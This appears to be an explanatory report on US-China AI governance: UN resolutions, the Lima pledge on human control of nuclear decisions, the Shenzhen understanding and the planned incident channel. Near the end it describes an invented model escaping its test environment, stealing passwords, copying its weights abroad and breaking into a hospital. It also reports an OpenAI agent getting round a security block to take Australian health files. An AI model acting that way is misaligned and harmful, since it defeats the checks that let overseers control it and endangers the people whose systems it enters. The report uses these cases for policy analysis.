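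China has built on its 2024 resolution by leading, with Zambia, a Group of Friends, an informal club of UN members interested in AI capacity-building. By May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). Fu urged the group's members to support the panel and the Global Dialogue, and warned against letting AI become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". This work is modest, but the American resolution has no comparable follow-up, and the US vote against the panel made it easy for China to claim to be the UN's more reliable supporter.

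### China's own organisation

China has also gone outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Wang Yi signed for China, and Xinhua lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other founders. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and will promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the organisation's founding document is a treaty. Joining a treaty commits a government to more than sponsoring a General Assembly resolution does, which may partly explain why 29 countries signed in Shanghai when more than 140 had sponsored China's resolution.

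The founders promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but the organisation is independent of the UN. If it grows, China will have a body for AI governance in China, and Beijing will find it harder to maintain that the UN is the main channel. For now the two are compatible, because the new organisation has done little that could compete with the UN's panel or dialogue.

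The agreement with Washington in September 2026 raised a similar doubt. A reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether China was changing its position, in a question that Sputnik's Chinese-language service printed at length. The reporter said that China had long favoured a broad multilateral approach, including ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control, while the Americans preferred a narrow one, limited to AI safety and to warnings between particular parties. The new bilateral arrangement, the reporter said, looked more like the American approach. Guo replied on 28 September that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel.

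Guo did not answer yes or no. He said that China "consistently" supported the UN's role and described the dialogue with Washington as "an important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). His claim of consistency is fair about the choice of channels, since China was already using both in 2024, when the Geneva meeting fell between the two UN resolutions. But the reporter had a point about the content, because at the UN China has mostly asked for help for developing countries, which a warning line between two governments does not provide.

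### Do the resolutions offer common ground?

Thomas-Greenfield hoped that the early 2024 negotiations would "serve as a model for future conversations" about AI, including its military uses. If they do, American and Chinese officials should be able to turn wording they have both signed into a bilateral agreement.

The American text has the most useful material. By co-sponsoring it, China endorsed testing before deployment and the exchange of good practice on "advanced artificial intelligence systems". These are close to what Bessent wanted to discuss in 2026, so a Chinese official who favours such an exchange can say that Beijing accepted the principle two years earlier. The clause on incidents is less useful because it concerns users and outside parties who report problems with a system, whereas the incident channel is for one government to warn another. Neither resolution deals with loss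 of control.

Geneva was also an early test of the idea, and the result was poor. Less than eight weeks after China co-sponsored the March resolution, the Chinese delegation returned to its government's own formula, AI that is "beneficial, safe, and fair". The founders of the Shanghai organisation used it again in 2026. An agreement that 193 countries can accept, when most of them have no frontier AI to restrain, is weak evidence of what the two leading developers would accept from each other.

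The resolutions have since lost much of their standing in Washington as well. According to a United Nations meeting record, the United States dissociated itself from a resolution on another subject in 2025, partly because the text reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, the UN programme that contains the Sustainable Development Goals. Both AI resolutions are based on that programme. An American negotiator could still use the March text's language on testing, but would probably not want to cite the resolution as its source.

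## What have the two presidents promised about human control of nuclear and other weapons?

The UN resolutions left out military AI, which the presidents have since addressed only briefly. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It is genuine but narrow, because it covers a single step in a nuclear decision and AI can influence most of the others. In Shenzhen two years later, according to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in other military decisions too. Neither government appears to have published a text of that understanding.

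### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima in 2024 during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the White House readout, they affirmed that it was necessary "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same wording, except with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Negotiators had evidently agreed on the sentence beforehand. When a reporter asked Jake Sullivan about this, he didn't deny it and replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

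China had never made such a statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, found that the American readout largely repeated the one from Woodside, and that the sentence on nuclear weapons was the only notable development.

The wording is weaker than Sullivan's description of it. He told reporters that the readout would state it "as an agreement", but the two leaders affirmed a need, which is not quite a promise to do anything. The sentence doesn't define "control" or mention AI, though the surrounding sentences connect it to AI.

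The published texts differ on other weapons. The White House readout adds that the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout includes neither this point nor anything on making AI safer. A few hours later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry released a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both points in nearly the American wording. So China accepted the sentence on military AI but left it out of the more prominent document.

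Biden had two months left in office. When reporters asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." Beijing seems to think the statement still stands. In October 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV recalled its sentences on nuclear weapons and military AI in *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme about a possible turning point for AI in the two countries.

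### Where the pledge came from

The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise in 2022. In June Britain said that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI. That summer the three countries submitted a joint version to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October the Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, not the actions that inform it or carry it out.

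Shortly before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge not to use AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, or in the control of nuclear warheads. Neither side's readout included such a pledge, though unofficial groups had been suggesting something similar. In May 2024, days before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western promise. In July, China suspended official arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

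That September, China declined to endorse the document from a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan of this, describing the Seoul document as one that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Beijing's decision-making.

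China's position probably changed mainly because of the form of the pledge. In Seoul in September, China would have joined a long document that other governments had drafted, while in Lima in November, Xi accepted one short sentence, dealing as an equal with the president of the United States. Beijing has long said that it would never use nuclear weapons first, which gives it little reason to automate a launch, but that was already true in September, so it doesn't explain the change.

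### Which steps of a nuclear decision the wording covers

Suppose a satellite detects heat that might be from a missile launch. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a government that wants to respond before it lands has to complete every step below in less time.

| Step | What happens | What AI might do | Does the Lima wording cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars pick up heat or moving objects | Filter out noise and flag suspicious signals | No |
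| Data fusion | Computers combine reports from many sensors into one picture | Match the reports and discard those that don't fit | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is under way, and whose it is | Estimate the probability of an attack, its size and its targets | No |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader and set out the options | Rank the options and predict the enemy's response | No |
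| Decision | The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons or withholds it | Nothing, if both sides keep their word | Yes |
| Transmission | Staff authenticate the order and send it to the crews | Route messages and check codes | Arguably |

Whether the Lima statement covers the transmission of an order is arguable. Software that altered or invented an order would defeat human control of the decision, but the statement doesn't stop either military from using AI to carry messages. Its wording doesn't cover anything that comes before the decision. If software detected an attack, judged it real and recommended a reply, and a president looking at a single screen had six minutes to say yes or no, the president would still control the decision in the statement's sense.

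The American formula of 2022 goes further, requiring a human at any point that is critical to "informing" the president, which ought to include the assessment and the advice. But it requires only that a person take part, and does not limit how much of the work AI does. Neither text covers steps short of nuclear use, such as raising the alert level or sending mobile launchers out of their bases, though these can frighten an adversary into acting first.

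Both militaries have reasons to use AI in the earlier steps. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said AI would help commanders process more information faster, while people still made the decision. According to the Pentagon, China is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch its missiles before incoming ones hit them. Under that plan, Chinese leaders would have minutes to decide and depend heavily on the first assessment they received.

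### Why a human in the chain may add little

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that sensors raise a million alarms, of which 10 are real attacks and 999,990 are false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds, faulty chips and the like. An AI system then confirms or dismisses each alarm. It confirms 99.9% of the real attacks (its sensitivity) and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the false alarms (its false-alarm rate).

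The system therefore confirms all 10 of the real attacks, near enough, and about 1,000 of the false alarms. Of the 1,010 alarms that it confirms, 10 are real. The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

P(real | confirmed) = (0.999 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. A machine that is right 99.9% of the time is wrong about 99% of the time when it reports an attack, because attacks are so rare that even a tiny share of the false alarms far outnumbers them.

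An officer between the machine and the president could check each alarm against independent evidence. In this example, which again uses invented figures, the officer rejects 99% of false alarms and passes on 99% of real ones.

| What the officer does | Real attacks passed on | False alarms passed on | Chance that an alarm passed on is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever the machine confirms | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
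| Checks one confirmed alarm in 20 and accepts the rest | About 10 | About 950 | 1% |
| Checks every confirmed alarm | About 10 | About 10 | 50% |

A human is "in the loop" in all three rows, but an officer who usually trusts the machine is almost useless as a safeguard. The officer will be strongly tempted to trust it after watching it correctly dismiss false alarms for years, and may well suppose that "99.9% accurate" means that a confirmed attack is 99.9% certain. Checking every alarm works only if the evidence is independent. If the officer's other screens draw on the same fused data, they will repeat the machine's mistake.

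The result depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If one alarm in 1,000 were real, as might be the case during a war, a confirmed alarm would be real half the time. So it makes sense for officers to take alarms more seriously in a crisis, but a false alarm would also do the most harm then.

Independent checking has worked at least once. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He also distrusted the new system. An officer who had seen a better system work well for decades might have been less inclined to doubt it.

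CCTV's programme retold a more recent case from the American network CNN. A US patrol was preparing to board a merchant ship after an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer looked into the report and learned that an analyst had prepared it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Chinese state television had an obvious interest in the story, but the mistake fits the table of steps well. The AI introduced an error into the assessment that led to the plan to board the ship, but made no decision itself.

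### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

After the meeting of 19 November 2026, Bessent called the understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways, which would have very different effects.

Bessent first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would affect the automatic guns that both navies' warships already carry to shoot down incoming missiles, which can fire faster than a sailor could approve each burst. He then said that AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would permit the guns. Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Every government already meets that standard, because people start every military campaign, and it would allow software to pick all the targets afterwards.

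Nobody has defined "major", and an action that is minor by most measures, such as an autonomous drone sinking one patrol boat near Taiwan, could start a war. The word "involved", which Bessent also used, is just as vague. It would cover a general who approves an operation and then leaves thousands of strikes to software. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

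The documents from Shenzhen don't clarify what the two presidents have promised about human control of weapons. On the same day, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a joint declaration, which the White House published as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It doesn't mention AI. The version in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points. In the last, the presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Another White House release, *ICYMI* (2026), promotes a Fox News interview in which Trump discussed "super intelligence",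 but he gave the interview hours before he sat down with Xi.

Trump's account of the meeting is vaguer than Bessent's and doesn't mention weapons. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't gone into what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That page seems to be a translation, so his exact words may have differed, though Reuters also reports that the two agreed guardrails were good. This was a change from the morning of the September summit, when Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice), according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The change was small, since on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen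 he also said that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

The only Chinese statement is Xi's remark that AI should stay under human control. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Trump mentions AI once, listing super intelligence with farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. Neither man refers to weapons.

Xi's phrase about human control was not new either. He had used the same Chinese words in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a passage about laws, monitoring, early warning and preventing misuse, CCTV reported. He used the phrase again at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). It is a standard expression for AI risk in general, so its appearance in the Shenzhen readout is weak support for a new military promise. On the public evidence, Bessent is slightly more likely to have given a general remark a military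 meaning than to have reported an unpublished exchange.

### How the two countries act elsewhere

If Trump and Xi did agree on what Bessent described, neither military would have to change much. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It didn't require a person to approve each shot, and it let senior officials authorise weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon has since put more emphasis on speed. Early in 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy memorandum calling for an "AI-first" fighting force, according to CCTV.

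China has sounded stricter, but it defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In 2018 it told a UN conference in Geneva that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. It then defined such weapons as ones that nobody can stop once they are in action, that kill indiscriminately and that can learn and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own but can be recalled by its operator.

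US and Chinese support for the documents produced at the REAIM summits has declined. Both countries endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the more detailed document in Seoul the next year. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

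In 2023 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, and China abstained. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on the same subject.

Late in 2025 the Assembly also voted on a resolution about the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear powers to keep such systems under human control and oversight and to publish policies requiring this. More than 110 countries voted for it. The United States voted against it, and China did not vote in favour, although their presidents had affirmed its central idea in Lima a year earlier.

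That doesn't mean either government wants a machine to launch its missiles. The resolution dealt with the whole command system, including warning and assessment, which the Lima sentence doesn't cover. It would also have given countries without nuclear weapons a standard by which to judge those that have them. Both powers seem willing to state the principle to each other in one short sentence, but not to let other countries define it in detail.

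### Are the pledges empty?

It can be argued that the promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons has little value. A promise has value if it stops someone from doing what they would otherwise have done, and there is no sign that either country planned to let AI decide on nuclear war. Sullivan conceded as much in Lima when he said that he saw no "imminent risk" of it. Three weeks earlier, the Biden administration had forbidden its agencies to take humans out of the steps that inform and carry out a president's nuclear decision. Xi commands the armed forces through the Communist Party, and handing the state's most important decision to software would go against how he governs, so neither president gave anything up by agreeing. A public statement also lets governments claim progress on military AI while they speed up its use everywhere else, and it is hard to see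 how either side could check that the other was keeping its word.

Sullivan replied that "you need to start somewhere". He was worried about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. On this view, the sentence matters mainly because later negotiators can extend it, and it is an advantage that it was easy to agree on.

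Stating a norm before anyone wants to break it has some value. An officer or engineer in either country who objects to giving software a larger role in nuclear command can quote their president. If one side later decided that only an automatic response could survive a surprise attack, it would have to abandon a public position to build one, and the other side would have grounds to ask about it. A government might still go ahead in secret. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows why the question is worth raising early. The Soviets built it in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, and they told the Americans nothing about it.

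Another short statement, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, has a history that supports both sides of the argument. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first made it together in 1985, during negotiations that both wanted, and two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. The five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, when there were no such negotiations, and it had no similar effect. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin was soon hinting at nuclear use. When Putin, Trump and Xi repeated the statement in Shenzhen, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for disarmament, told Reuters that it was "positive" but that "We need much more than rhetoric."

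By that comparison, the Lima statement has achieved little so far. The two governments have not extended it to warning systems or to the advice that leaders receive, and they have not set up talks between the people who run their nuclear forces. Shenzhen was an unusually good chance to do more. The presidents of the three largest nuclear powers were together, signing a text with a paragraph on nuclear risk, and two of their countries had already accepted the sentence on human control. They could have added Russia to it in one line, but perhaps Moscow objected, or perhaps nobody proposed it. Instead they promised a nuclear dialogue, which has no date. That dialogue would be a natural place to discuss whether human control should extend to the steps that inform a decision, as it did in the American formula of 2022.

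## How do the AI dialogue and the incident channel agreed in 2026 work?

The AI Dialogue was given a date, unlike the nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen. Its only known exchange so far was between Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. There appears to be no public record of the session due in November. The incident channel is at an even earlier stage. The two governments have agreed to have one but have published almost nothing about who will use it, for what, or how fast.

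### How the talks resumed

Trump's second administration at first showed little interest in discussing AI with China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that deal with AI. Xi revived the subject when he met Trump in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he listed AI as an area for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.

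Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced the first agreement to talk. The Wire China cites American media reports, never officially confirmed, that listed three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. The reports were probably right, because all three topics have come up since. The incident channel deals with unexpected behaviour, Bessent's account of Shenzhen deals with weapons, and Xi has raised misuse.

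Bessent disclosed the agreement first, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May, according to Malay Mail (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo said the presidents had agreed to hold "dialogue between the two governments". He gave no date or agenda and named no agency. DigiChina's forum of specialists in US–China technology relations, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, considered the "uncertain promise" of the channels from the visit. However, Trump and Xi were likely to meet four times in 2026, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), and each meeting gave officials a helpful deadline.

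The two countries took four months to hold a first session, compared with six after Woodside. At the New York trade round, the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI safety problems, according to Phoenix TV (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the same day that export controls on advanced AI chips were not on the agenda. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), but people close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 that the two sides had mainly stated their attitudes and concerns. The two accounts are compatible if Bessent mainly wanted the channel, which the presidents approved within the week.

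Xi and Trump discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi says that the two countries can continue their AI dialogue, compare views on risks and benefits, and prevent misuse together. Trump replies that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. His reply is much warmer than what he had written that morning, when he said he wanted to leave AI alone. The readout helps explain Wang Yi's later statement that the presidents had agreed to prevent misuse. In it, Xi suggests doing so, but Trump's reply does not address the suggestion.

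The two governments then published nearly identical texts. The American text said "by November" and the Chinese text "in November", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American one, but this hardly matters now. The different names for the technology could cause more trouble. On 29 September Trump signed an order renaming AI "super intelligence" throughout the US government, according to CCTV, so American officials may find it hard to sign any joint English text that says "AI". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. A Chinese duty officer warned of an "SI incident" might therefore think it was much worse than an ordinary model breaking into a server.

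### Who runs the dialogue

Neither September text names an agency, and two Chinese ministries have described the talks differently. The Foreign Ministry calls them an intergovernmental dialogue, the name it used for the Geneva channel in 2024. According to a CCTV News report on its 24 September briefing, the Commerce Ministry said that He Lifeng and Bessent, the lead on each side, had held the first dialogue on AI "under" the trade consultation mechanism. Global Times left that qualification out of its headline, which made the New York talks sound like the first AI dialogue of any kind. The official Chinese list then numbered the AI Dialogue separately from the results of the trade consultations.

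So the next session could be the second meeting of either the trade negotiators or the body that met in Geneva. Who attends would depend on which it is, because diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw those talks as a pillar of the wider relationship, much like the earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Washington has moved towards the Chinese approach by giving the subject to the Treasury.

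Bessent appears to run the American side, as he negotiated the channel and has spoken for the dialogue ever since. It is less clear who runs the Chinese side. He Lifeng held the first exchange, but Wang Yi, who outranks the other diplomats, also sat in on the White House talks.

Handling AI through the trade mechanism has advantages. Bessent and He Lifeng first met in Geneva in May 2025 to wind down a tariff war, and the New York round was the eighth in sixteen months. Trade negotiators will be meeting anyway, so they don't need to arrange separate AI talks. Under the Biden administration, the two governments held one meeting of their AI channel and failed to arrange a second in the next eight months. Both trade leads can also take a proposal straight to their presidents, which neither head of delegation in 2024 could easily do.

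The main drawback is that negotiators who exchange tariff cuts for purchases may start to treat AI safety as another thing to exchange. Greer kept chips off the agenda in New York, but the officials who would discuss them were in the same delegations. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Phoenix TV that the two countries should not attempt a comprehensive agreement or a grand bargain on AI at this stage. He would separate the issues into levels and tracks and handle each reciprocally. That separation is harder to maintain when one team handles everything.

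The dialogue also depends on a trade truce that may not last. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the big disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open after the Shenzhen summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the newest American chip rule and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente. If Beijing suspended the trade talks in protest, it would suspend the AI Dialogue too, unless the Foreign Ministry took over the dialogue.

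Neither the Treasury nor the Chinese Commerce Ministry tests AI models. This matters a great deal for a warning line, which somebody has to answer at any hour, and a trade delegation has no overnight staff. It may not matter for a twice-yearly meeting, since experts can travel with the delegation.

### The November agenda

Bessent said in his speech of 10 November that, in the next stage, the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare their best methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted each government to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

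The three directions proposed by 玉渊谭天 overlap with this only in part. They are the commentary's own suggestions, not an official agenda.

| Subject | Bessent | 玉渊谭天 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared categories and grades of AI risk | Not mentioned | Comes first |
| Warnings of serious incidents | Yes | Yes, with binding rules on scope and timing |
| Testing before release | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Human judgement | Yes | Not mentioned |
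| A larger say for China and other countries | Not mentioned | Yes |

Incident warnings are the only subject on both lists. The Chinese commentary puts risk categories first because neither side can report a "major risk" until both know what counts as one, and their categories differ widely. 玉渊谭天 compares a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee with one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Chinese framework has three classes: risks inherent in the technology, risks in its use, and the secondary effects of its use. The MIT framework has seven, including discrimination, privacy, misuse and the safety of AI systems. According to the commentary, Americans worry about whether AI will bring catastrophe, while Chinese people worry about the specific harms that appear in practice.

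Testing may have more Chinese support as a topic than the table suggests. In Caixin, Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That goes further than Bessent's offer to exchange methods, which did not include imposing duties on companies. Wider participation looks much harder to achieve. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

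### Did the November session take place?

There appears to be no public record of a separate session, and so no list of participants or result. This is fairly good evidence that none took place, because both governments commented on the New York exchange within days and both would have had reason to publicize that they had kept their promise. But officials may have met without saying so.

The White House could also count the Shenzhen summit as an exchange held on time, since Bessent attended and had said the summit would "advance" the dialogue. That would be generous, because Trump described only a general conversation about "minimum guardrails", and nobody has reported any discussion there of testing methods or of how the channel would work.

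ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Chinese outcome list published by Xinhua says that each president intends to attend the summit the other is hosting, but it doesn't mention any AI business for Miami. The meeting would be a convenient place to name the two offices that will run the incident channel, but neither government seems to have announced a plan to do so.

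### The incident channel, part by part

The idea of a channel is older than the September summit. Sun said that Track II groups had already discussed a notification system. The two founders of AI Safety Connect, an organisation with close ties to the UN, told 玉渊谭天 that they had long worked towards such a channel. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said on CCTV that there had been earlier discussions about a "red telephone" for AI, by which he meant something practical and basic.

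It is unclear whether the channel is open yet. In the days after the September summit, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, said on the same programme that he understood it had begun to operate. Six weeks later, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Rudd has good contacts in both capitals, but he may have meant only that the two teams could now phone each other.

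Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. In the table, "settled" means both governments have published the point, "unsettled" means someone close to the talks has addressed it but the two sides have not publicly agreed, and "unknown" means there seems to be no reliable public statement.

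| Part of the design | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Both governments agree to establish a channel for incidents | Settled |
| Operation | Rudd understands that it is running; no official confirmation | Unknown |
| Trigger | "AI incidents" in the Chinese text, "serious" ones in Bessent's account | Unsettled |
| Sender | Bessent implies the government of the country whose model is involved | Unsettled |
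| Office at each end | Nothing | Unknown |
| Speed | "Prompt" in reports of Bessent's remarks, with no number of hours | Unsettled |
| Data | 玉渊谭天 lists this among the points to decide | Unsettled |
| Duties of the receiver | Nothing | Unknown |
| Penalty for staying silent | 玉渊谭天 wants a rule | Unsettled |
| Secrecy of the notice | Nothing | Unknown |

The trigger for a notice is the hardest part to write. If it is "confirmed loss of control", engineers may argue for days over whether a model has escaped or a thief has copied it. If it is "any unexpected behaviour", American companies alone could produce several notices a day, and the recipients would soon stop reading them. Zhu Yan, a Chinese researcher who has worked with Western AI safety groups, also pointed out to 玉渊谭天 that Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". A notice about an AI 安全 incident could therefore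 concern a model that misbehaved or a hacker who broke in, which call for different responses.

A workable trigger for notification would probably depend on effects that the other country can observe. A government would have to notify the other when a model developed in its country has acted without permission on computers in the other country, or seems likely to. This rule would avoid arguments about what counts as loss of control and cover the cases in which the other side is most likely to suspect an attack. It would leave out accidents contained within one company, even though other developers might learn a great deal from them. 玉渊谭天 wants those cases reported too, because without a reporting system nobody keeps a record of incidents that could show how the risks are changing.

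Penalties seem the least realistic of the Chinese suggestions, because the other side would have to discover a hidden incident before it could object. A government that hides an incident will usually hide it from its own public too. It has a better reason to send a warning if it expects the other side to find out anyway, since early notice makes it easier to believe that the incident was an accident.

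### A model escapes

In this invented example, an American company is testing an unreleased model overnight. The model gets around the limits on its test environment, uses stolen passwords and copies its weights, the files of numbers that make it work, to rented servers in Guizhou in south-west China. From there it looks for more computing power and breaks into a provincial hospital's network.

Nobody notices for five hours. Then an engineer in California sees that a huge file has been sent outside the company. The company first suspects theft and needs another six hours to conclude that the model sent the file itself. Its lawyers want to be certain before they tell anyone, so the company doesn't call Washington until the fourteenth hour. Even then, it is not obvious whom to call. CAISI knows how to test models, the FBI investigates break-ins, and the Treasury runs the dialogue with China.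 Officials from all three have to agree that the event is a "serious incident", although it has harmed no one in the United States. They might manage this by the twentieth hour.

Meanwhile, the hospital's staff find the intrusion in the ninth hour. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators up to four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure only one. Chinese officials may therefore know by the thirteenth hour that someone is attacking a hospital from servers rented through an American account. Washington will not be ready to send a warning until the twentieth hour, and its contents will be the same as what a government would write if its spies had just been caught.

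A shorter first message would help. Within an hour of the engineer's discovery, the American office could report that a model might be running on computers in China, that no government agency had sent it, and that details would follow. This message would require no proof and reveal no secrets. Some would be false alarms, but these would do little harm if both sides expected a few. However, the company would have to call within the hour, and an agreement between two governments cannot compel that without a domestic law.

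The second message is harder because it would tell Chinese officials where to find the model's weights. To contain the model, Chinese engineers need the server addresses, the stolen accounts and some idea of what the model can do. But the servers hold a complete copy of an unreleased American model, and Washington has used export controls for years to keep China from catching up in AI. Chinese officials could promise to delete the model, but Washington could not check that they had not copied it first.

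The company might therefore prefer to say nothing, log in to the servers and delete the files itself. That would mean breaking into computers in China, and it would look like a second attack to people in Guizhou. Before a real case arises, the two governments need a rule about what the receiver may do with a foreign model it finds. Neither government seems to have raised the subject in public.

If the model is Chinese and the servers are in Virginia, Beijing may have less to lose by revealing where a copy is running, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. But a private cloud company would control the servers, so the US government would have to persuade or order it to act.

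AI Safety Connect's founders are now discussing a plan to save some of these hours by having laboratories in the two countries talk to each other directly while coordinating with their governments. Engineers could pass on technical details much faster than diplomats. But an American company would still have to worry about sending information on a frontier model to a Chinese competitor, and Beijing couldn't be sure from a company's call that the American government was not involved.

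A milder version of the case has already happened between friendly countries. In June 2026 a security control blocked an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data, according to CCTV. The agent got round the block, entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. A trigger limited to escaped models would have missed the incident because the agent did not copy itself anywhere, but Beijing would have wanted a warning if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry.

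### How earlier US–China lines have worked

American and Chinese leaders have had a direct phone line since 1998, but it failed its first serious test a year later. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said the bombing was a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for a week.

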